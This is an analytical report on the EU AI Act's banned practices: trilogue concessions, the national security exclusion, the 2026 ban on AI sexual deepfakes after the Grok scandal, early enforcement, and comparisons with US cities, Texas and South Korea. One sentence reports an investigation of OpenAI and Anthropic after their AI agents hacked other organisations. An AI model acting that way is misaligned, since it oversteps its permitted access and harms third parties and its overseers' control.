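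The published texts are more reliable evidence of what each side gave up. Parliament kept all four of its new bans in some form, along with a shorter list of crimes and a stricter approval procedure for live facial recognition. It gave up the full ban on live identification, including the part that applied to private companies, and the ban on most searches of recorded footage. It also dropped the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, accepted the word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction, and agreed to exclude national security from the law.

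Most of these concessions concerned police, border guards and intelligence services. Parliament got bans that applied mainly to employers, schools and private companies, and the governments kept some freedom for their own authorities. This fits the trade that Parliament was reportedly considering in November, but without minutes, outsiders cannot tell which concession was exchanged for which ban.

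The voting rules help explain why the governments did so well. The nine that backed the national security exclusion, including France and Italy, could have blocked the whole Act. The Council can approve a law only if the countries in favour have at least 65% of the EU's population, and the other 18 had about 57%.

Parliament could also have blocked the Act, but it had more to lose if the negotiation failed. Without the Act, there would have been no new ban on live facial recognition, and police could have kept using it under national law and existing data protection rules. A government that wanted the technology could tolerate that result, but for MEPs who wanted a ban, even one with exceptions was better than none, and they had only a few months left before the elections.

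Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* describes a group of governments, led by France, that was still seeking changes to the deal in late January 2024. EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) also names Germany. All 27 ambassadors nevertheless approved the text on 2 February, and Parliament followed on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The national security exclusion

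The Commission had proposed to exclude only military AI, and Parliament agreed. The Council added defence and national security, and the final Act excludes all three. The exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. None of the Act's rules, including the bans, apply to such uses.

Suppose a domestic intelligence service runs live facial recognition in a railway station solely to follow suspected foreign spies. The AI Act does not require the service to get a court's approval, register the system in the EU database or assess the effects on people's rights. If the police then use the same cameras and software to look for a shoplifter, the Act applies, and Article 5 prohibits the search.

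Maggiore and colleagues warn that a government could call a climate demonstration a matter of national security and put it under AI surveillance. The Act does not define national security or require any authority under it to approve the label in advance. A parliamentary source who took part in the negotiations told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

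Surveillance outside the AI Act can still be unlawful. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who works on digital rights, expected the exclusion to have little practical effect because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, pointed to rulings by the Court of Justice in 2020 and 2022 on telecoms companies that had kept customer data for national security reasons. The Court held that EU law still bound these companies and that states must justify any appeal to national security.

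Those rulings concerned other laws, and Article 2(3) expressly covers private companies. The Court could nevertheless read the exclusion narrowly, especially where a company sells the same product to police forces and intelligence services. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less hopeful about such remedies because oversight usually begins after someone's rights have been violated, and the people affected are often in no position to complain.

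### Did lobbying change the list or only the wording?

The table compares the objections described above with the results. A dash means these letters, papers and leaked minutes contain no objection of that kind.

| Parliament's demand | Objections from vendors and trade groups | Objections from governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on live identification by police | Restore the Commission's exceptions | Keep exceptions; seven wanted more crimes on the list | Ban with exceptions |
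| The same ban for private companies | Airports, stadiums, casinos and others need the technology | Not in the Council's text | High-risk |
| Ban on most searches of recorded footage | Would slow down investigations | Not in the Council's text | High-risk |
| Ban on emotion recognition in four settings | Threatens vendors and safety products | Four were critical, mainly of including police | Banned in two settings, except for medical or safety reasons |
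| Ban on biometric categorisation | Would block useful tools, such as bias checks | France wanted to protect police searches | Narrower ban, with exceptions |
| Ban on predicting individual crime | – | Four opposed a complete ban | Narrower ban |
| Ban on scraping face images | – | – | Almost as Parliament wrote it |
| Ban on exporting prohibited systems | Harms European firms; other rules exist | Not in the Council's text | Dropped |

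Opponents mostly changed the wording of the bans. The Commission's four original prohibitions and Parliament's four additions are all in the final Act. The demands that failed completely were to ban most searches of recordings, ban exports, and extend the ban on live identification to companies.

Lobbying for bans probably did affect which practices were listed, though MEPs may have reached the same conclusions without it. As García Majado points out, the EU's data protection bodies and its Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, had already recommended in 2021 the bans that Parliament later added. That year, 123 organisations also signed a joint statement calling for a law that did more to protect fundamental rights.

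The influence of the companies that opposed bans is harder to isolate, because governments had usually asked for the same thing first. The Council had already widened the police exceptions in December 2022, nine months before Eurosmart asked for the Commission's text to be restored. Vendors did worse where their interests differed from those of the police. MorphCast's founder had objected to a ban that covered schools and workplaces, and the ban survived in those two settings.

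The clearest signs of industry influence are two small exemptions. In their October letter, the trade groups warned that a ban on emotion recognition could catch safety products and that a ban on categorisation could stop developers from checking for bias. The final Act has an exemption for each, neither of which Parliament had proposed. The letter may have helped, but both problems were obvious enough that government lawyers could have noticed them without it.

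The scraping ban, which was most clearly aimed at Clearview, passed almost unchanged. No government is on record as defending the company's practices.

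## The 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images

The first eight prohibitions took almost four years from the Commission's proposal to the day they applied. The two newest, which cover AI-made sexual images of real people who did not consent and AI-made child sexual abuse material, took about a year. In the summer of 2025, few of the governments and organisations the Commission consulted were asking for new prohibitions.

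### The first Article 112 review

In May 2025 the European Commission began gathering views for its first Article 112 review. It consulted the member states through the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. Most of the representatives present saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, and nine governments confirmed this in writing. They considered a revision premature because the bans had applied for only three months and enforcement had not begun.

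A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed additional prohibitions. This figure may understate the demand, because the consultation was mainly about the high-risk rules and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Several respondents raised the problem of AI systems that generate nude images.

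The Commission also examined the 3,791 incidents recorded in the OECD's database between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or were a matter for other EU laws, such as those on copyright. About 10% concerned AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. After also setting aside hypothetical risks and missing labels, the Commission had about 30% left, or roughly 1,100 incidents. About two-thirds of these involved a practice that Article 5 already banned or one similar enough to be worth checking.

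Two kinds of incident stood out because Article 5 did not clearly cover them. One was scams, such as a call in which an AI-made voice imitates a relative who needs money. The Commission thought that the bans on manipulation and exploitation might apply if the victim lost enough money, and it decided to wait to see how national authorities interpreted them. The other was sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the same two bans did not apply, because someone else uses the victims' pictures, possibly without their knowledge, and the software does not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

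The Commission avoided giving exact proportions because many of the database's summaries were too short to classify. The database's reliance on media reports matters less here than it did for emotion recognition at borders, because the Commission only had to show that people were using AI in this way and that none of the existing bans applied to find a gap in Article 5.

The incidents in the study ended seven months before the scandal that made the subject urgent. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, still did not include a ban. The study's analysis may not have been finished by then, but the problem was already known. DeepNude, the best-known early nudification app, had appeared in 2019.

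### The Grok scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let people edit any picture on the network with Grok. Many used it to undress women in photos, often in public replies to the women's own posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the number of nude images was much smaller. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts that number in the thousands and says some showed minors. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked edits that put real people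 in revealing clothing.

Until then, someone who wanted such an image usually had to look for a specialised app. X made the tool available to hundreds of millions of people and displayed the results where the victims, their colleagues and their families could see them.

Authorities could act under existing law. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, data protection authorities issued a joint statement, which, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, represents the position of 61 authorities worldwide. They particularly blamed the image generators available on widely accessible social media, and reminded developers of their legal obligations.

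This helped with X more than with the rest of the market, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A typical nudification website has far fewer.

### How the ban got into the Omnibus

The scandal broke while Parliament and the Council were working on the Digital Omnibus. Spain and France proposed using it to add a prohibition. Finland objected that this could cause delay. The danger was real, because the high-risk rules would start to apply on their original date if the Omnibus did not become law before 2 August 2026.

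There were also doubts about legal scope, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus to simplify the AI Act, and a new prohibition does not obviously do that. The final wording seems to respond to this concern. In recital 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators argued that the amendment would protect women and children, but also that it would clarify companies' obligations, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". The second reason is rather weak, because companies had no such obligations until legislators created them.

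The Council included a ban in the negotiating position it adopted on 13 March 2026, and Parliament did the same later that month. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, with leading the push for the ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

On 20 May, the Commission published its review, the first result of the official procedure for deciding whether the EU needed a new prohibition. Negotiators had already agreed on one 13 days earlier. In the review, the Commission reported a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis, and still described the Omnibus as under negotiation.

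The scandal best explains the timing, because the evidence had been accumulating since at least 2024 without leading to a proposal. But a scandal would not have been enough if the ban had threatened something governments wanted. Their police forces had little use for software that undresses people, whereas many wanted facial recognition. Supporters could also add the ban to the Omnibus, which was already going through the legislative process and had a fixed deadline. Without it, they would have had to persuade the Commission to propose a separate amendment.

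### What the two prohibitions cover

Point (ba) covers an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given explicit consent to that particular image or recording, so posing for nude photographs does not count as consent to an AI-made video.

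Most of the details are in recital 12. An image is realistic if it credibly depicts the person's face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting, so a convincing nude of a politician on the moon would count but a cartoon would not. Intimate parts include exposed buttocks and female breasts, but the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and nothing sexually explicit. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok, such as those of women in bikinis, would therefore remain legal under the AI Act.

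Paragraph 1b also allows editing an existing intimate picture if the change does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. For example, someone may brighten the picture or replace its background.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the material can be wholly synthetic, with no real child in it. The only exception is for people with a legal defence under national law, such as police officers investigating abuse or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban. Point (ba) has no such exception for testers, so they would presumably have to use pictures of consenting adults.

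Paragraph 1a narrows both prohibitions. A provider breaks the law by placing a system on the market or putting it into service only in one of two situations:

- **Purpose:** the provider intends the system to make such material.
- **Missing safeguards:** such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

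Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator to design posters does not break the law, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

The ban does not cover people who make such images for personal, non-professional purposes, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, therefore goes too far in writing that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make them. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is not a deployer, so only other laws can apply to him. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise producing sexual deepfakes without consent and then making them public, where this is likely to cause serious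 harm. National laws still vary. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany did not yet treat such deepfakes as a separate offence, although its justice ministry was drafting a bill.

### Three systems under the new rules

The simplest case is a website that invites visitors to upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a nude one. The provider's advertising makes its purpose clear, so an authority does not have to examine any filters. Adding a box for customers to tick, confirming that the person in the picture has agreed, would hardly be enough. Under recital 12, a system made for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and the box records only the customer's claim. But a company that verified the identity and consent of every adult in its pictures could lawfully offer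 such a service.

A company might run a general image generator on its own website. Because the generator can draw realistic bodies and edit photographs of real people, some users will foreseeably try to make sexual images of real people, and the company has added filters that refuse such requests. Whether it complies depends partly on the meaning of "reproducible", which the legislators did not define. If one attempt in 20 gets past the filters, a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and it would be hard to call the result a fluke. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance after 50 attempts is about 0.5%. An authority will have to decide where between these cases a result becomes reproducible.

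If the result is reproducible, whether the ban applies depends on the safeguards. Recital 12 lists examples, including removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them.

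A single failure does not automatically put the company in breach. Suppose someone discovers that describing a request as a medical drawing gets past the filter. The company must correct this once it observes the misuse or receives a report. If it ignores reports for weeks while users share the trick, it will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

An open-weight model is the hardest case. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model has learned, so that anyone can download, run and change it. If another company trains the model further on pornographic pictures and sells the result as a nudification app, that company is the provider of a system made for a banned purpose, and the law clearly applies to it.

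The original developer's responsibility depends on how much the other company had to change. If users can remove the safety filter by deleting a line of code, that is probably not a "significant technical modification", and the developer may be responsible for releasing an inadequately protected system. If they have to retrain the model on new pictures, the developer has a better defence. But a hobbyist can do some retraining in a few hours on a gaming computer, and the law does not specify whether such a quick and cheap change can be technically significant.

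The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Legislators partly accounted for this in recital 12, which limits the duty to correct misuse to measures that are reasonable for the way a provider distributes its system, and gives open-source releases as an example. The developer could also argue that it never supplied an AI system. Article 5 applies to systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights might therefore escape a prohibition that would apply if it had also built a simple website for using the model.

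In recital 12, legislators stated that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to make such images. A company may keep an unprotected model in its own laboratory but may not put it on the market in that form. A system's capabilities still matter, because paragraph 1a lists "capabilities" among the features that can make the banned output foreseeable. None of the eight earlier prohibitions mentions what a system is capable of.

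Companies had to interpret these terms without official guidance until the ban applied on 2 December 2026. That day, the Commission published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). They will complement the guidelines from February 2025, which were also late, but only by two days and without a further round of comments. This time, a small company with an image generator faces the Act's highest fines while the guidelines are still a draft.

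### The case for the ban

Spain was one of the governments in the Council that pressed for the prohibition. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that studies automated decision-making, also welcomed the plan. Its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) describes sexualised deepfakes as a form of gender-based violence that overwhelmingly affects women. It also warns of a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation, since a woman who expects such images in response to a public statement may decide not to make one. The targets include politicians such as the Austrian MEP Lena Schilling, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

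Banning the tool also has a practical advantage over prosecuting its users. A single website can serve a huge number of people, most of them anonymous. NewsIreland.EU cites an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that leading nudification sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU. Some visits may not have produced any images, but even a small fraction would be more cases than police could investigate one by one.

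The evidence for this ban is much stronger than it was for most of the prohibitions in the 2021 proposal. The Commission could not name a product that manipulated people subliminally, whereas nudification apps are sold and advertised for this purpose and have identifiable victims.

The obvious alternative to a ban was labelling. The AI Act already requires companies and other professional users to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and this remains the main rule for most deepfakes. A label can remove much of the harm from a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, because that harm depends on viewers believing it. It does much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing the content afterwards, or being transparent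 about it, was "not nearly enough".

This is a good reason to treat sexual deepfakes differently from others. It does not by itself explain why scams are monitored more closely instead of having their own ban, because labels are useless against scammers too, who would leave them out. A better explanation is that the same voice generator can read an audiobook or imitate a grandson in trouble, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. A nude image of a real person is usually easier to recognise, although software cannot determine whether that person has consented.

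### Objections to breadth and procedure

EDRi, which had campaigned for broader bans on biometric surveillance, objected to the breadth of this ban and to legislators bypassing the Article 112 review.

The concern about breadth is most convincing for general image generators. A provider that fears a fine of 7% of its turnover has good reason to block anything that might be risky, including lawful sex education, medical pictures and art. Its users cannot easily challenge a refusal, and providers face no fine under the AI Act for blocking too much. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who supported the ban, also wanted legislators to design it so that it would not affect legitimate uses.

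In the final text, legislators excluded unrealistic art, pictures of people who cannot be identified, and medical and virtual try-on applications used with consent. They also provided for emergencies in which a patient cannot consent. In recital 14, they defended the bans as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The exclusions are fairly precise, so the remaining danger is mainly that cautious providers will block more than the law requires.

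The objection to the procedure also has some force. Article 112 does not oblige Parliament and the Council to wait for the Commission, but waiting would have had advantages. The Commission's Omnibus proposal contained no new prohibition, so its supporting analysis could not have compared this ban with alternatives or estimated its cost. The original 2021 proposal had a similar weakness.

The review did not fill this gap. The Commission had rejected the suggested malware ban because other EU laws seemed to cover the risks, but for sexual deepfakes it explained only why two existing bans in the AI Act did not apply. It did not examine whether data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the directive on violence against women were enough together. There are good arguments that they were not, since none of them directly forbids selling a nudification app.

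A longer procedure probably would not have changed the decision on dedicated apps, which have almost no lawful use. It could have improved the rules for general image generators and open-weight models, where companies most need to know what counts as adequate. The legislators left most of that question to later guidelines.

### Is it still a ban if safeguards make a system lawful?

The new rule works much like a traditional prohibition for nudification apps, because a system whose purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent is banned however good its filters are. For a general image generator, legality depends on the safeguards, which is how the Act normally treats high-risk systems. The table compares the rules for adult intimate images with those for high-risk uses in Annex III.

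| | App made for intimate images | General image generator | High-risk system in Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it lawful | Reliable proof of each depicted person's consent | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, and correction of misuse | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other requirements |
| Assessment required before sale | None | None | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself |
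| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Applies from | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The middle column describes a duty to install filters, which most people would not call a ban. It is risk management with higher fines, and the legislators practically acknowledged this in recital 14, where they described the prohibitions as "limited to requiring providers to implement" safeguards if a system is not intended for such material.

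In paragraph 1a, the legislators wrote the safeguards into the article itself. The other prohibitions also have conditions, but these come mostly from non-binding guidelines. For example, the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if a provider has taken suitable precautions, and it considers safeguards when it assesses social scoring.

In one respect, the rule for general image generators is even less preventive than the high-risk rules, because it requires no assessment before sale. An authority that wants to intervene after release must show that the banned output was foreseeable and reproducible and that the safeguards were inadequate.

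Still, classifying image generators as high-risk would have been awkward. They do not fit any of the eight areas in Annex III, so legislators would have had to add a new one. The requirements would not have applied until December 2027, and they would have covered every image generator in the new area, including ones that cannot produce realistic people. A ban under Article 5 could apply a year sooner and target a single kind of output.

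Treating the two kinds of product differently also makes sense, because nearly every use of a nudification app is harmful and most uses of a general image generator are not. But both rules are called prohibitions, even though a company with a general image generator can comply by improving its filters, while one with a nudification app has to abandon the product or obtain consent.

How strict the rule for general generators is will depend on how "adequate" is interpreted. Copying competitors' filters will not be enough if they fail too often, because the safeguards must also make the banned images sufficiently unlikely. But neither the article nor the recitals specify how unlikely, and a provider that serves a billion requests a year could meet a strict-sounding failure rate and still produce thousands of such images.

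## Enforcement in Europe and bans in other countries

No fine or court ruling under Article 5 had become public by early December 2026. The closest thing to a case was a warning that Italy's data protection authority gave a software company under data protection law. The first eight bans had applied for 22 months by then, but most authorities had held their full powers for only four months.

### When enforcement began

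Sources disagree about when enforcement began because the AI Act introduced it in two steps. The article on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains most of the powers to investigate products and take them off the market, followed on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum counts from the first date and the European Commission from the second. The second date is more realistic for most countries, since the Commission noted in May 2026 that governments were still designating their authorities.

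In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission argued that people could rely on the bans in national courts even before any authority was ready to enforce them. An employee who suspected that software was reading her emotions could have asked a judge to stop it, but she would have had to find the evidence and pay a lawyer herself.

Denmark gave its authorities enforcement powers a year early through Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), which took effect on 2 August 2025. The law lets inspectors enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on the spot. They can order a company to comply and temporarily stop it from supplying a system that may be dangerous. Breaking a ban can lead to a fine. The law does not cover live facial recognition by police, because the EU ban on that practice does not bind Denmark, which has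 an opt-out from EU justice policy.

Governments have mostly divided enforcement of the bans among existing regulators. The table shows three examples. The French and Irish entries follow the Future of Privacy Forum's descriptions from early 2026.

| Country | Who supervises which bans |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government: manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, scraping and emotion recognition. Data protection authority: crime prediction and biometric categorisation. Court administration: the courts' administrative use of AI |
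| France | Data protection authority: crime prediction, scraping, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and live identification. Audiovisual regulator and consumer protection directorate: manipulation and exploitation |
| Ireland (proposed) | Central Bank: financial services. Workplace Relations Commission: employment. Media regulator and data protection authority: parts of the rest |

In a 2025 law, Italy chose its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency to oversee AI. It was still drafting the decree on their powers in July 2026, when its data protection authority gave an opinion on the draft (Garante Privacy, 2026). Even Denmark still had a gap in August 2026, when B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that it had not named a national supervisor, presumably for the transparency duties that had just begun to apply.

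Dividing the work this way uses what each regulator already knows. A labour inspector, for example, understands call centres better than a new AI agency would. But the Future of Privacy Forum expects fragmented enforcement, and a company that sells one product in several countries may face regulators who view it quite differently.

The Act also lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined. A police force or welfare office that breaks a ban may therefore face no fine, even though the bans on social scoring, crime prediction and live identification were largely a response to what governments might do.

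### Inspections, a warning and a redesign

Danish inspectors appear to have been the first to check for prohibited practices. In September, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that the first inspections were complete and had included telemarketing. Telemarketing was a sensible place to look because call centres that monitor their employees' moods are a standard example of banned emotion recognition.

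The Italian case concerned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan whose plug-in analyses what employees write in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams and estimates how stressed they are. Employers buy it, and employees choose whether to switch it on. Garante Privacy (2026) opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports and inspected the company in June 2025. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes what followed:

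- In December 2025 Myndoor told the authority that it had rebuilt the system. It now identified users only by an anonymous code.
- Employers could get a weekly report on overall stress levels, but only if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. Only one company had ever received such a report.
- On 14 May 2026 the authority warned Myndoor that giving employers these reports would probably break the law, because some employers might work out who was stressed. It told the company to make even indirect access impossible.

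The Italian data protection authority closed its investigation into Myndoor without establishing a violation or imposing a fine (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor*). In the podcast episode *AI Act loophole?*, Bateman concludes that the company got around the workplace ban by presenting the tool as a perk for employees.

The warning matters more for how the authority read Article 5 than for its effect on Myndoor. The Commission interprets the workplace ban as limited to biometric data, which would exclude a plug-in that analyses written messages. The Italian authority still cited the ban, and took it to mean that employers must not receive information that AI has inferred about their staff. This reading fits the ban's purpose and literal text. But the authority was using its data protection powers, so its reading does not settle what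 Article 5 means.

Myndoor's redesign is the clearest documented change to a product during an investigation that involved Article 5, though data protection law was probably the main reason for it. HireVue and Microsoft had given up emotion recognition before the Act existed, and X restricted Grok's image editing almost a year before the ban on sexual deepfakes applied. Some nudification apps were still online on the day that ban took effect. A ban can also discourage companies from launching a product, but nobody has counted such cases.

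The EU's own enforcement has begun with general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that by the end of July 2026 the office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The case apparently does not involve a prohibited practice.

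### Exporting what the EU bans

European companies may still export systems that Article 5 bans, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. Parliament tried and failed to close this gap in 2023, and campaigners raised it again during the debate on the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations, objects that European companies can still profit from human rights violations abroad. The organisations contrast lawmakers' haste over sexual deepfakes with their silence about exports, and criticise a "selective recognition of harms" that depends on which victims get attention from politicians and the media.

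In 2020 Amnesty International reported that the Dutch company Noldus had sold emotion recognition software to Chinese public security agencies. Noldus replied that its product was a research tool and unsuitable for mass surveillance. The AI Act's bans, which took effect in 2025, would not stop a similar sale today.

Other EU law covers part of the problem. The 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, lets governments require an export licence for surveillance technology if the buyer may use it for repression. This supports the industry's argument that export rules already existed. But a licensing officer has to judge each sale, often knowing little about the buyer, whereas the same product is illegal within the EU whoever buys it.

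Industry groups also argued that an export ban would need a different legal basis from the rest of the Act. That is true, but the EU already has a separate law that, since 2006, has banned the export of goods with no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs. Legislators could write a similar law for a system whose only purpose is, for example, to infer people's religion from their faces. A ban on exporting live facial recognition would be harder to write, because European companies may legally sell it to European police.

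### City bans in the United States

American cities banned police facial recognition before the EU proposed the AI Act. On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to forbid city departments, including the police, from using the technology or any information obtained from it. The ban was part of a broader ordinance that requires the board's approval for new surveillance equipment. Supporters of the ban pointed to studies of racial bias and to a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, suggested a moratorium instead, in case the technology improved.

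The police had tested facial recognition but were not using it at the time, so the ban did not change their work. Boston's police were not using it either when the city council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The city's police commissioner had called the technology unreliable. That month IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to the police. Portland, Oregon, then went further than any large city before it by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

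By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted the technology, by Reuters' count. Several soon changed their minds:

- **Virginia** stopped local police from using facial recognition in 2021 unless the state legislature approved. A year later it allowed them to use software that had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests.
- **New Orleans** banned it in December 2020. In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to investigate violent crimes.
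- **California** banned it in police body cameras for three years from 2020 and let the ban expire.
- **San Francisco** kept its ban but weakened the rules around it. It had to add an exception within months, because the original wording covered ordinary phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. In 2024 voters let the police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before the board approves a policy.

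Better software or the rise in crime could explain the repeals, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Virginia's 98% accuracy requirement suggests that accuracy had been the main objection, and a ban based on doubts about accuracy becomes vulnerable when the software improves.

Some police officers got around the bans that remained. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them since 2019. The department acknowledged that these requests broke the city's rules, but it faced no penalty. Officers in Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring police department. These numbers are small for several years of policing, so the bans probably prevented most searches. The true numbers may be higher, because a request by phone may leave no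 record.

A more serious case arose in New Orleans, where the city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects but not general scanning of the streets. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving automatic alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. The police chief had paused the alerts a month earlier. The network belonged to a non-profit organisation, so the city had neither bought a system nor asked for a search.

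San Francisco's ordinance covers information that police obtain from someone else's system, but the problem there was the lack of consequences for violations. The AI Act addresses police use of other people's systems by covering anyone who acts on behalf of the police, but a force that simply accepts a tip from a private camera owner could argue that nobody was acting on its behalf.

### Texas and the question of intent

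The first version of Texas's AI law resembled the EU AI Act. The Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione introduced it in December 2024. It set duties for developers and users of high-risk systems and banned practices including manipulation, social scoring and inferring people's emotions without consent. Technology companies and free-market groups objected that it would burden business and drive away investment. In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with a much shorter bill, which became law in June and took effect on 1 January 2026.

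The high-risk duties for companies and the ban on emotion recognition were removed, but several other bans remained. Companies in Europe had also fought mainly against the high-risk rules.

The surviving bans mostly depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Systems made with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes are illegal. The law also bans systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. The ban on social scoring uses wording close to the EU's but applies only to government bodies.

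Suppose a companion chatbot repeatedly encourages a depressed user to hurt himself. Nobody at the company wanted this, but training had rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with people. In the EU, the effect can be enough for a violation, unless the company took suitable precautions. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that someone intended that result. The Commission's 2021 proposal also required intent, a weakness that the Council and Parliament removed.

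EU and Texas law differ just as much on sexual deepfakes. Both ban nudification apps. A general image generator with poor filters can also violate the EU ban. The Texas ban applies only to systems whose sole purpose is making such images, and the generator's many other uses show that this was not its sole purpose.

An intent requirement protects developers from liability for misuse they could not foresee and makes the law easier to obey, since a company normally knows its own aims. But anyone who avoids writing those aims down can easily escape the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and a company has 60 days to fix a problem before he can sue. The maximum penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $200,000, plus daily amounts if a violation continues.

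### South Korea's law without bans

South Korea's parliament combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it almost unanimously in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It prohibits no AI practices outright, but it regulates "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk systems, for uses such as hiring, loan decisions and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. Operators must manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight.

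Civil society groups had asked for a list of prohibited systems like the one in Article 5. They had already helped defeat an earlier bill's principle that companies could launch AI products first and face regulation later. But the government presented the law chiefly as a way to promote the industry, and start-ups complained that even the remaining duties were too vague. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than 20,000 euros), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

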